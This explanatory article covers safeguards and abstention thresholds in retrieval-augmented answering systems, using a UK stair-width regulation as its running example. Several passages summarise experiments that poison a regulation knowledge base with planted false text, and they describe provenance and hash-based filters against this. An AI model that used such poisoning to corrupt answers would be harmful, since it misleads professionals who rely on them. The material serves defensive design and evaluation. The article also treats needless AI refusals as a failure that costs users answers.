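# Layered safeguards and abstention in retrieval-augmented language model answers

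## How retrieval-augmented answers are produced and where they fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of texts, called the corpus, for passages relevant to a question. It gives the passages and the question to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Without retrieval, the model has only its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without a passage. Retrieval supplies material that is newer than the training data, private, or too detailed for the model to remember reliably, and it gives the reader a source to check.

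Retrieval-augmented answers can still be wrong. The search can miss the right document, the document can be out of date, or the model can misread a good one. Designers therefore add safeguards at several stages. Each safeguard at a given stage is called a layer, and it can pass, change or stop an answer. The system can also abstain, which means declining to answer all or part of a question because support is lacking.

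Suppose that in November 2026 an architect is about to apply for approval of a new block of flats in England whose top storey is 20 metres up. The block has two common stairs, one of them a firefighting stair, and the architect asks a building regulations assistant for the minimum width of the other. The answer is 1100 mm, from paragraph 3.63 of Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety, as revised by the UK government's *Amendments to the Approved Documents* (2024) with effect from 30 September 2026. Under that paragraph, a common stair in a building with a storey at 18 metres or higher should be at least 1100 mm wide between the walls or balustrades, ignoring handrails that intrude by up to 100 mm on each side. The older text still applies to projects whose notice or full application went in before 30 September and whose building work gets far enough within 18 months of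 that date, so a colleague who applied in August with the same stair may need a different answer.

### From document to answer

Before a retrieval-augmented system can answer questions, someone chooses its documents and software indexes them. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes building such a system from the UK Approved Documents, which involved downloading the official files and recording each one's name, source and hash in a manifest. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it reveals any later change to the file. Software then cut the text into 850 chunks, and an embedding model turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The framework, LightRAG, also used a language model to extract a graph of 12,113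 entities and 22,751 relations from the same text, whereas simpler systems search only the chunks.

The stair question can already go wrong at admission. The UK government's *Fire safety* page lists the editions of Approved Document B. The current volume on dwellings incorporates the 2026 amendments and is collated with amendments for 2029, so the same file contains text that applies today and text that does not apply yet. The page also marks a booklet of March 2024 amendments "No longer current", but the booklet that took effect in September 2026 has March 2024 on its cover as the date of first publication. Sorting files by that date would not distinguish the two booklets.

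The system then turns the question into a vector as well and looks for the nearest chunks. Many systems rerank these candidates with a slower model that reads each one together with the question. The configuration in He's thesis retrieved 40 candidates, passed 20 chunks to the language model and skipped reranking. With that setup, the architect can get an answer based on paragraph 3.63 only if one of those 20 chunks contains it.

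The model now drafts an answer of "at least 1100 mm", citing paragraph 3.63. A verifier, usually another model, checks whether the evidence supports the draft. One common method uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to predict entailment, meaning whether a passage, if true, establishes a claim. A validator then applies fixed rules to the finished text, checking that the cited paragraph exists and contains the figure 1100. Finally, the system releases all, part or none of the answer. If the architect left out the application date, for instance, the assistant could give the current width and decline to confirm which edition governs the project.

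### What goes wrong

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) groups errors by the stage at which they arise and divides them into narrow categories, such as fabricated content, misinterpretation and confused dates. The shorter list below is enough for designing safeguards, and it includes an example of each failure from the stair question.

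- No relevant passage: the index lacks Approved Document B, and the model gives a width from parametric memory.
- A relevant but insufficient passage: the search returns only the opening sentence of paragraph 3.63, under which a stair wide enough for everyday use will do for escape, and the 1100 mm sits in the next chunk.
- A fluent passage that is wrong or outdated: the search returns an old trade article with a width of 900 mm.
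- The right passage ignored or misread: paragraph 3.63 reaches the model, which applies the 1100 mm to firefighting stairs only.
- An unsupported addition: the answer gives 1100 mm and adds, with no passage behind it, that inspectors tolerate 1050 mm.
- A broken or misattributed citation: the figure is right, but the answer cites a paragraph that does not exist, or one about something else.
- A needless refusal: paragraph 3.63 is there in full, and the assistant replies that it cannot find a width.

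Insufficient passages can easily mislead a model because they look much like sufficient ones. Sufficient context is retrieved text that contains enough information for a definite answer, whether or not that answer is true. Text can be on the right topic and still be insufficient. The UK government's *Approved Document K* (2013), which covers protection from falling, has a heading on the width of stair flights. It gives 1200 mm between walls and 1000 mm between handrails for buildings other than dwellings, and 900 mm for stairs within the entrance storey of a dwelling on a severely sloping plot. None of these figures is for a common stair in a block of flats. A search for "minimum stair width" could easily rank them near the top, and a model inclined to answer a question about a common stair could then give one of them. The figures may also change, since the Building Safety Regulator opened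 a review of this guidance on 19 October 2026, according to Designing Buildings' *Call for evidence on Part K of the building regulations* (2026).

An outdated passage is even harder to detect, because nothing in the text shows that it is outdated. LABC Warranty's *Guidance on communal staircase widths*, an undated trade article, recommends 900 mm for a non-firefighting stair in an apartment block and 1100 mm for a firefighting stair. It is clear, specific and on topic, but the September 2026 change has superseded it for the architect's tall block. The article's 900 mm is the width between handrails, whereas the new paragraph's figure is the width between walls, so a stair with rails 100 mm deep on each side would satisfy both. An answer that gives only "900 mm" leaves out where the width is measured.

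Readers also cannot rely on an answer's tone to judge its accuracy. In an experiment by He with false material planted in the corpus, accuracy among the answers given fell by 21.6 percentage points, while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points.

Even when given the right passage, models sometimes answer wrongly or refuse to answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 such failures across four small models. In the largest, with 7 billion parameters, 61% of the failures were text with no meaningful connection to the passage and 24% were refusals. These models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages will not carry over to a leading model, though both kinds of failure may still occur there at lower rates. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examined the model's internal processing and found that correct answers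 drew on the evidence through deeper, more distributed paths constrained by the question, while errors followed shallower paths dominated by the retrieved text.

Published error analyses differ on where most errors arise. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) examined 200 wrong answers and traced 74.5% to searches that failed to retrieve the evidence. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) found that 64.5% of failures arose after retrieval and reranking. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributed 32.5% of errors to retrieval and 31.0% to generation, although retrieval's share reached 47% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

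These results conflict less than they appear to, because each gives shares of the errors remaining in one particular system on particular questions. If a team improves its search, generation errors will make up a larger share of the total even if the model gets no worse. A designer therefore cannot assume that another system's breakdown applies to their own. These counts can also miss errors caused by outdated evidence, because a benchmark that labels certain passages as correct evidence has no obvious way to classify a passage that used to be correct.

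### Which layer can detect which failure

The table lists the failures and four kinds of layer. "Yes" means the layer has access to the information it would need to detect the failure.

| Failure | Source and retrieval checks | The model's own abstention | Verification | Output validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant passage | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the draft makes a claim anyway | In part, if a rule demands a citation |
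| Relevant but insufficient passage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong or outdated passage | Yes, from edition and origin | In part, if other passages or parametric memory conflict with it | No, if it sees only that passage | In part, if a rule checks the cited edition |
| Right passage ignored or misread | No | No | Yes | In part, if the figure is absent from the source |
| Unsupported addition | No | In part | Yes | In part, for figures |
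| Broken or misattributed citation | No | No | Yes, for misattribution | Yes, for broken citations |
| Needless refusal | In part, if it recorded that the context was sufficient | No | No, there is no draft to check | No |

Verification has the most entries in its favour, but it cannot catch the error caused by the outdated trade article. It checks whether the passage entails the answer, and the article does entail "900 mm", even though its information is no longer accurate. Only a layer with information from outside the passage, such as a register of current editions, can catch this error.

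The last row is nearly empty because these layers work by stopping answers, and a needless refusal is an answer that should not have been stopped. Each layer added to the system creates another chance of a needless refusal.

A "yes" is also very weak evidence of performance. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested the faithfulness score from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, on 400 answers that experts had confirmed were unfaithful to their sources. At a threshold of 0.7, the score flagged 36.8% of them. In 38% of the misses, parametric memory had overridden the passage, which is the kind of error such a check is meant to catch.

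### Defence in depth

If every safeguard lets some errors through, the natural response is to use several. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth. They first placed physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world, and later added successive levels of protection for those barriers, each coming into play if the previous one fails. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes five levels, from preventing abnormal operation, through controlling accidents, to emergency response outside the plant.

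This works only if the levels do not fail together, and the IAEA report calls their independence "a key element". A single fault that defeats several layers is called a common-cause failure. A fire, flood or earthquake, for example, can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known case, the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, which knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries at once. Independence has proved hard to achieve even in an industry built around it. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) lists it among the things that still need strengthening after more than 25 years of experience.

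Computer security adopted the same idea, which the US Department of Defense had defined in a directive by 2002. Ee and colleagues describe how security practitioners use the term more loosely. Some sort their defences into physical, technical and administrative ones, while others arrange them along an attacker's path from the network's edge to the data. The second arrangement resembles the layers of a RAG system. Ee and colleagues also warn that redundancy, which protects hardware when a part wears out, carries over poorly to software, whose failures tend to be systematic. A second copy of a verifier will tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

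In the architect's case, the outdated article acts like the tsunami. It misleads both the model that drafts the answer and the verifier that checks the draft against the article, so the two layers together may protect much less than their separate error rates suggest. The comparison with reactors is weaker in another respect. A reactor can be shut down safely, and the nearest equivalent here is abstention, but abstaining leaves the architect without a stair width. Any evaluation of the assistant has to count that as a drawback.

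### Counting good and bad answers

Suppose the assistant drafts answers to 100 questions, and experts judge 80 of the drafts good and 20 bad. The layers release some drafts and stop the others.

| | Released | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Bad drafts | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, here 70%. Risk is the share of those answers that are bad, here 6 out of 70, or about 8.6%. The 6 bad drafts that got through are false acceptances, 30% of all the bad ones. The 16 good drafts that the layers stopped are false rejections, 20% of all the good ones. Without the layers, coverage would have been 100% and risk 20%. A stricter setting would usually lower both coverage and risk.

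Whether the layers improved the assistant depends on which questions are counted, so he reports two accuracies. Strict accuracy covers only answered questions, and in this example it rises from 80% to about 91%. Plain accuracy covers all questions and counts a refusal as wrong, and it falls from 80% to 64%. Plain accuracy therefore penalizes a system for refusing even when its corpus lacks the answer and refusing is correct. Strict accuracy doesn't penalize refusals at all, so a system could score 100% by answering one easy question and declining the other 99.

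Studies also define "bad" answers differently, as some count wrong answers and others count unsupported ones. If a study defines risk as lack of support, an assistant's reply of "900 mm" would pass because the trade article supports it, even though it is wrong. A reply of "1100 mm" from parametric memory, with no supporting passage, would fail even though it is right.

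## Deciding when a system should answer and when it should abstain

Whether a system should release a doubtful answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If a draft has probability p of being correct, releasing it scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This average is positive when p exceeds L/(1 + L), so the system should answer only above that threshold. The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (L = 1), and 0.8 if it does four times as much (L = 4).

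Abstaining usually has a downside too, since it leaves the architect without a stair width. If abstaining scores −a, releasing the draft is better whenever p − (1 − p)L exceeds −a. This lowers the threshold for p to (L − a)/(1 + L).

The rule comes from research on classifiers with a "reject option". According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), Chow derived the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the underlying probabilities are known, and El-Yaniv and Wiener later laid the foundations of selective classification in learning theory. In practice, designers don't know those probabilities, and most of their work is estimating them.

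### A worked example

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions. Its draft answers have a 0.95 probability of being correct on 500 of them, 0.75 on another 300 and 0.40 on the last 200. The table shows the expected results as the assistant answers more of the questions, with no penalty for abstaining.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Risk | Score if L = 4 | Score if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
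| The 0.95 group | 50% | 5% | 375 | 450 |
| The 0.95 and 0.75 groups | 80% | 12.5% | 300 | 600 |
| All | 100% | 22% | −100 | 560 |

When L is 4, each answer in the 0.75 group loses a quarter of a point on average, so answering those 300 questions lowers the score from 375 to 300. When L is 1, the same answers gain half a point each on average. Two organisations could therefore run the same model on the same documents and be right to choose different thresholds. A penalty for abstaining, a, also lowers the threshold. When L is 4 and a is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.7, and answering the first two groups scores 200, compared with 125 for answering only the first.

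The risk column shows averages, which can hide groups of answers that are not worth giving. At L = 4, an answer is worth giving if its chance of being wrong is below 20%. The 12.5% risk at 80% coverage is under that limit, but it combines 500 answers that are wrong 5% of the time with 300 that are wrong 25% of the time, and those 300 lose points overall. Before loosening a threshold, a designer should check the error rate among the answers the change would add.

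The penalty for a wrong answer, L, is often hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), which gives the example of an autopilot that can disengage, instead sets a maximum risk and looks for the highest coverage that meets it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats this as one of three versions of the problem, alongside fixing the penalties and fixing the coverage. A risk target still implies a view about penalties, though, because a team that releases the 0.75 group is acting as if a wrong answer loses at most 3 points.

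### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

Telling a model the scoring rule may not be enough to make it abstain when it should. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proposed stating the rule in benchmark questions, and showed that rewarding each abstention with L/(1 + L) points creates the same incentive as an error penalty of L. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether small open models, mostly of 3 to 8 billion parameters, follow such a rule. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

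Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all scored worse than a system that always abstains. Newer models may do better, but it is still safer to have the model or a separate scorer produce a confidence score and to apply the threshold in ordinary code, where a developer can inspect and change it.

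Setting that threshold takes five steps:

1. Collect questions like those that users ask, run the whole system on them, and have experts label each draft good or bad.
2. Record the confidence score of each draft.
3. Sort the drafts by score and compute coverage and risk at every possible threshold.
4. Pick the threshold with the best score under the chosen costs, or the one with the highest coverage within the risk target.
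5. Measure coverage and risk again on labelled questions that played no part in the choice.

The last step matters because step 4 favours thresholds that happened to do well on one sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv guarded against this by comparing the target with an upper bound on the true risk instead of with the observed risk. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their method guaranteed at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence while classifying about 78% of the images. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a similar procedure for language models. The procedure chooses candidate thresholds using one half of the labelled data and tests them on the other half, from strict to permissive, stopping at the first one whose upper bound exceeds the target. If none passes, the system always abstains.

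Such bounds require more labels than people tend to expect. To show with 90% confidence that risk is below 5%, a team needs 45 released answers with no errors, or 77 with one error. At 50% coverage, only half the drafts are released, so the team has to label about twice as many. Estimates are least stable at very low coverage, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out, because few answers remain.

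Plotting the results of step 3 gives a risk-coverage curve. Risk should fall as coverage decreases, because the system drops its least confident answers first. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026), a RAG system answered 52.6% of questions correctly on a set with deliberately biased evidence. Dropping the least confident 20% of answers raised accuracy to 62.0%, and dropping half raised it to 78.0%. These figures imply that about 85% of the answers in the first 20% dropped were wrong, but that by half coverage the system had also discarded about a quarter of its correct answers. A standard relevance scorer produced a nearly flat curve on the same questions. Its scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, and no choice of threshold can fix that problem.

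### Checking calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. To check calibration, evaluators usually sort labelled answers into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. If a bin contains 100 answers with an average score of 0.90 and 75 are correct, the gap is 0.15. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

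Well-calibrated scores do not necessarily rank answers well. In the worked example, 78% of all drafts are correct, so a scorer that gave every draft 0.78 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. *NOVA* (2026) therefore evaluates RAG confidence scores on both expected calibration error and AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The rule that compares p directly with L/(1 + L) needs calibrated scores. Choosing a threshold from labelled answers requires only a good ranking, because the labels let us measure the risk at each score.

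Raw confidence scores are often badly calibrated. Kotte (2026) tested six open models on extraction, question answering and classification in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* and found average confidence between 74% and 97%, while error ranged from 3% to 80%. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration was worse when none of the retrieved passages supported the answer and became very good once a single supporting passage was present. Confidence scores are therefore least reliable when the search has failed, which is a reason to combine them with a separate check for sufficient context.

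Fitting a simple correction to labelled answers can improve a score's calibration, but the score may still be poor at ranking answers by hallucination risk. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) tested a score that combines model uncertainty with how far the answer's meaning drifts from the evidence. In controlled tests, its calibration error was 0.035, compared with 0.072 for a corrected baseline. On 875 human-labelled answers from another source, its AUROC was only 0.643.

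### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction turns labelled examples into a threshold with a statistical guarantee, without assuming that the confidence scores are calibrated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe a version that filters the individual claims in an answer:

1. Take n labelled calibration questions and split each drafted answer into separate claims.
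2. Score every claim, for example by how strongly the reference text entails it.
3. For each question, find the lowest threshold at which all the surviving claims are true.
4. Sort these n thresholds and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the team will tolerate.
5. For each new answer, delete the claims that score below that threshold.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, everything left in a new answer is true. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new question together with the calibration questions wouldn't change the probabilities. The new question's own threshold is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 thresholds, so it falls at or below the chosen threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee still holds with a poor scorer, but the chosen threshold is higher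 and the method removes more of the answer. With too few calibration questions, the method deletes everything. For example, with 18 questions and a 95% target, the method needs the 19th threshold, which doesn't exist.

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. The system in the earlier example of 100 drafts therefore has a 94% success rate, since only 6 questions ended in a bad answer, even though 8.6% of the answers it released were bad. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a much wider gap between these two measures. They tested GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, on questions from real web searches with a 95% target. After filtering, 96.4% of the responses contained no unsupported claim, but only 9.7% were non-empty, and just 72% of those were fully supported.

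*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, tests a system that chooses its own follow-up searches. On a similar set of questions, GPT-6 Luna's drafts were fully supported 65% of the time. Filtering at a 95% target raised this to 89% among the non-empty responses but left only 17% of responses non-empty. On trivia questions, 51% of responses remained non-empty. Both experiments used 60 questions per dataset and a language model to label the claims, so the exact percentages are rough, but these limitations don't explain the large loss of coverage.

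Risk control, a related group of methods, better suits designers who care about the answers users see. These methods bound the error rate among released answers, so refusals don't count toward it. They guarantee, with a confidence such as 90%, that the true error rate is at most a chosen limit α. The guarantee isn't certain because the calibration sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye et al., 2026) applies risk control to a system with two chances to answer. The model first answers from parametric memory. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, the system retrieves passages and tries again, and if the new uncertainty is above a second threshold, it abstains. For each pair of thresholds, the method counts released answers and errors on labelled questions, then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true risk were above the target. It certifies the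 pairs for which this is sufficiently unlikely, with a correction for testing many pairs, and uses the certified pair that lets the system answer the most questions.

On trivia questions with a 15% risk target, the system using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 99.6% of questions with 14.0% error, and used retrieval for about 40% of them. On the web-search questions, always retrieving gave slightly more correct answers at the same target (734 against 709). For a building regulations assistant, the first step of answering without retrieval would be a mistake whatever its measured risk, because the answer would lack the current text and checkable source that retrieval provides.

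Some risk targets require heavy abstention. Kotte shows that if a system's risk at full coverage is μ, any method that lowers the risk among released answers to α must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of questions. In the worked example, μ is 22%, so a 10% target requires abstaining on at least 13%. The assistant could abstain that little only if its scores ranked the wrong drafts below nearly all the right ones. If the scores distinguish only the three groups, it would have to abstain on about a third of the questions. This calculation takes a minute and can save a team from calibrating for a target that requires more abstention than it could accept.

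All these guarantees also depend on the labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes this point about systems that write database queries, where a lenient test of correctness changes what a certificate means. If the labels record only whether a passage supports the answer, the method could certify an assistant as low-risk even though it still gives the outdated "900 mm".

### When the corpus changes

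Suppose the team behind the stair assistant calibrated it in August 2026, before the rule on stair widths changed. The passage, the draft and the confidence score can all be identical in August and October, so the team can't tell from the score that the answer has become wrong. October's questions are no longer exchangeable with August's, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. If the certified risk was 5%, a tenth of released answers are now wrong because the rules changed, and the rest still have a 5% error rate, the real risk is 14.5%.

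Updating the documents doesn't restore the guarantee either. New text changes the chunks, search results and scores, but the threshold is still based on the old scores.

Experiments show that a filter or threshold calibrated on one kind of data can perform poorly on another. When Chen and colleagues calibrated their filter on claims from a different model, the share of fully factual answers fell below the target at stricter settings, most sharply on mathematics. Planting plausible false claims in the test answers also pushed the share below target. Adding enough similar claims to the calibration data brought it back up, but left many more answers empty. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the system's risk before any abstention exceeded the target, and in 14 of them the risk of the released answers still exceeded it. Moon found a similar but weaker effect.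 At the 0.75 setting, a threshold calibrated on trivia questions did worse on questions about less popular subjects than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

The standard remedy is to recalibrate, which Jia and colleagues recommend when the questions, corpus or model change substantially. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) proposes recalibrating continually on a sliding window of recent data. This works only if correct labels arrive quickly, but an architect may not learn for months that a width was wrong. Kotte also tested a method that adjusts the threshold after each labelled answer. It helped with gradual change, cutting violations from 60% to 4% in one test, but failed on the same 14 abrupt transfers, so it may not help when new regulations take effect on a fixed date.

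Changes like the stair amendment are also predictable. The government published it in 2024, so the team could have labelled questions under the new text in advance and switched the documents and the threshold together on 30 September. For changes that arrive without warning, SHIFT-JEV switches to the stricter of two thresholds once it detects a shift. This limits the damage, but it can't help when the scores look normal and only the correct answers have changed.

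### Alternatives to a flat refusal

When a draft falls below the threshold, the system has several options besides declining to answer. The right one depends on why the draft lacks support.

| Response | In the stair case | Works best when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search again | Search for "common stair" and the current edition | The corpus probably holds the answer | Takes time and gives a bad draft more chances to pass |
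| Ask the user | Ask when the application went in | One missing fact decides the answer | Annoys users if it happens often |
| Answer in part | Give the current width and decline to say which edition governs | Some claims have good support | The user may overlook what is missing |
| Show sources without a conclusion | Link to paragraph 3.63 | The user can interpret the text | An outdated source can still mislead |
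| Pass to a person | Send the question to a building control specialist | Errors are costly and experts are available | Expensive and slow |

Letting the system search again after a draft fails raises the chance that a bad draft gets through. Suppose a bad draft has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt. If the system makes up to three independent attempts, stopping when a draft passes, that chance rises to about 66%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the increase would be smaller, but the team should still calibrate the threshold on the whole loop and not just one pass.

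Some direct evidence supports partial answers. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that decides claim by claim what to include. On test data, it included 95.9% of the critical claims, and 2.6% of all the claims it included lacked support. A plain threshold included the same share of critical claims, but 4.9% of the claims it included lacked support. A partial answer could also be conditional. The architect could be told that the minimum is 1100 mm for a new application, with a warning that an earlier application may fall under the older text.

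Referral to a person changes the cost rule. Suppose the expert always answers correctly, which earns 1 point, and the time and money spent on referral subtract c points. Referral then earns 1 − c, and the system should answer only when p exceeds 1 − c/(1 + L). With L = 4 and c = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9. In the worked example, the assistant would answer the 0.95 group and refer the other 500 questions, for a total of 625 points instead of 375. A good alternative to answering therefore justifies more abstention, provided that the experts can handle the load. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* suggests that people could also review answers flagged as unsupported. In each of its controlled tests, some threshold flagged such answers with at least 95% precision, though it caught only the clearest cases. Reviewers would waste little time on false alarms, but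 many bad answers would go unflagged.

### The harm of abstaining too much

A system that abstains too often is useless, and abstaining may not protect its users. An architect who gets no answer might turn to the outdated trade article or to a chatbot with no safeguards. Whether stopping drafts is worthwhile depends on L. In the earlier example of 100 drafts, the layers stopped 14 bad drafts and 16 good ones. If abstaining carries no penalty of its own, this gains 14L points and loses 16, so the layers help only if L is above about 1.14. If each of the 30 abstentions also loses half a point, L must be above about 2.2.

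Five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggest that users often fail to recognise doubtful answers and hold back, which makes it harder to favour answering over abstaining. Across the experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from an AI model, which was usually wrong because the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail.

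In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with access to it. A replication found 44% and 3%. The later experiments paid some groups 10 cents for a correct answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. With payments, people consulted the AI less often when they had the choice and answered more accurately when they had its advice, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, participants who saw it declined 7% of the time even with payments, compared with 39% for those who didn't see it.

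Without payments, participants with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without AI. The wrong advice evidently replaced some correct answers that people would have given on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. The payment scheme is the cost rule with L = 1, under which a person should decline when less than 50% sure. The last experiment's results imply an average loss of about 6.5 cents per question with the advice displayed and under 1 cent without it.

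These results are good evidence that a designer shouldn't set L low on the assumption that users will catch mistakes. They are weaker evidence for abstaining as often as possible. The researchers didn't test advice that is usually right, and with such advice, fewer "I don't know" responses could be an improvement. The participants were answering film trivia for small sums, whereas an architect has professional duties and can open the cited paragraph. None of the experiments included an assistant that declined to answer, so we can't tell from these results whether its users would suspend judgment too or look for an answer somewhere less reliable.

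## Checking sources and retrieved passages before an answer is written

The thresholds in the previous section apply once a draft exists. Other checks can run earlier, on the documents and on the passages the search returns, and some errors are much easier to stop at that stage. For example, the outdated trade article can get past a verifier, but a check on its origin could keep it out of the system. The table lists these checks in the order they run.

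| Check | Catches | Lets through | What to do on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Files that nobody approved | Errors in approved files | Hold the file until a person reviews it |
| Provenance | Chunks from unlisted or altered files | Old editions still on the list | Drop the chunk and search again |
| Edition and date | Superseded text and text not yet in force | Text with missing or wrong dates | Switch to the governing edition, or ask the user for a date |
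| Relevance | Off-topic passages | On-topic passages without the answer | Rewrite the query or search elsewhere |
| Sufficiency | Passages that leave the question open | Passages that give a false answer | Search for the missing fact, then consider abstaining |
| Conflict | Passages that disagree | Passages that share an error | Settle it by edition, or show both and abstain |

### Admission and provenance

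Admission decides which files enter the corpus. Provenance filtering then checks that each retrieved chunk comes from one of those files, using a list of approved files and their hashes. In the system that He built, the filter ranks chunks by a combined score:

score = α × similarity + β × trust − γ × outlier

Similarity measures how close the chunk is to the question. Trust rises if the chunk's file is on the list and its hash matches, and falls if the software can't trace the chunk to the list. All approved files get the same trust value, so trust separates listed from unlisted text but can't rank one approved file above another. The outlier term penalises suspicious patterns, such as a chunk that ranks in the top ten for one search method but is absent from the others.

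A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone listed it, so the trust term doesn't measure whether the content is accurate. The filter also treats a genuine but unregistered amendment exactly like a forged one, and in building regulations the newest amendment is often what users most need. He therefore recommends letting only a few people add documents, through an authenticated, logged process. The team behind the stair assistant would also need someone to register each official amendment before it takes effect.

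The team has to decide which documents to admit before indexing them. LightRAG writes descriptions of entities and relations by merging text from several documents, and these descriptions don't show which document each statement came from. If the team filters chunks only when a question arrives, wording from a rejected document can still reach the model through the descriptions, as He found with both planted text and a genuine unregistered amendment.

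According to *Beyond Training* (2026), four major commercial vendors log retrieved sources and generate citations, but none yet offers customers cryptographic provenance for the corpus itself.

### Edition and date

Similarity search can't distinguish an old version of a document from a new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit, so the system needs dates stored separately from the vectors.

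The simplest store is a list of which document replaced which, and when. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses such a list and treats a document as out of date if its replacement came on or before the date the question asks about. This rule is too coarse for the stair question because Approved Document B mixes current and future text in one file. Each paragraph therefore needs its own dates, and the assistant has to compare them with the date of the application as well as today's date. Legal informatics has long made this distinction by recording separately when a rule is in force and when it applies.

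*VersionRAG* (2025) makes search version-aware by organising documents into a graph of versions and routing each question through it. On a test of questions about versions, it reached 90% accuracy, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

Models do much worse when they have to work out for themselves which version of a document applies. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani (2026) tested nine recent models on 3,050 questions about customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. The models scored 59.7% when they had to infer the right version from an implied date, but only 26.7% when they had to notice that the version supplied did not apply to the question.

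He ran a small test of this ability on 12 September 2026, 18 days before the amendments to the Approved Documents took effect. On each of the two indexes that contained the amendments, the system answered one of five questions by presenting a provision not yet in force as current. It also failed both questions that asked which document a value belonged to. It answered correctly when asked directly whether a provision was in force, so it could find the date but often left it out when the question was about something else.

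Outdated passages can also cause a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise get right, according to research described in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. In that research, stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped larger models, so it makes sense to attach the edition and dates to every chunk the model receives, even after filtering.

### Relevance scores and corrective retrieval

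A relevance check scores how well each remaining passage matches the question. Corrective retrieval-augmented generation (CRAG), a design from 2024, uses these scores to decide what the system does next. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describes the procedure. A small evaluator model gives each passage a score between −1 and 1, and the system takes one of three actions:

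- If any passage scores above an upper threshold, the system splits the passages into short strips and keeps the most relevant ones.
- If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web.
- In all other cases, it combines the trimmed passages with web results.

The thresholds for one set of trivia questions were 0.59 and −0.99. Because the lower threshold is so close to the minimum score, the system rejects a whole set of passages only when the evaluator scores every passage as almost certainly irrelevant.

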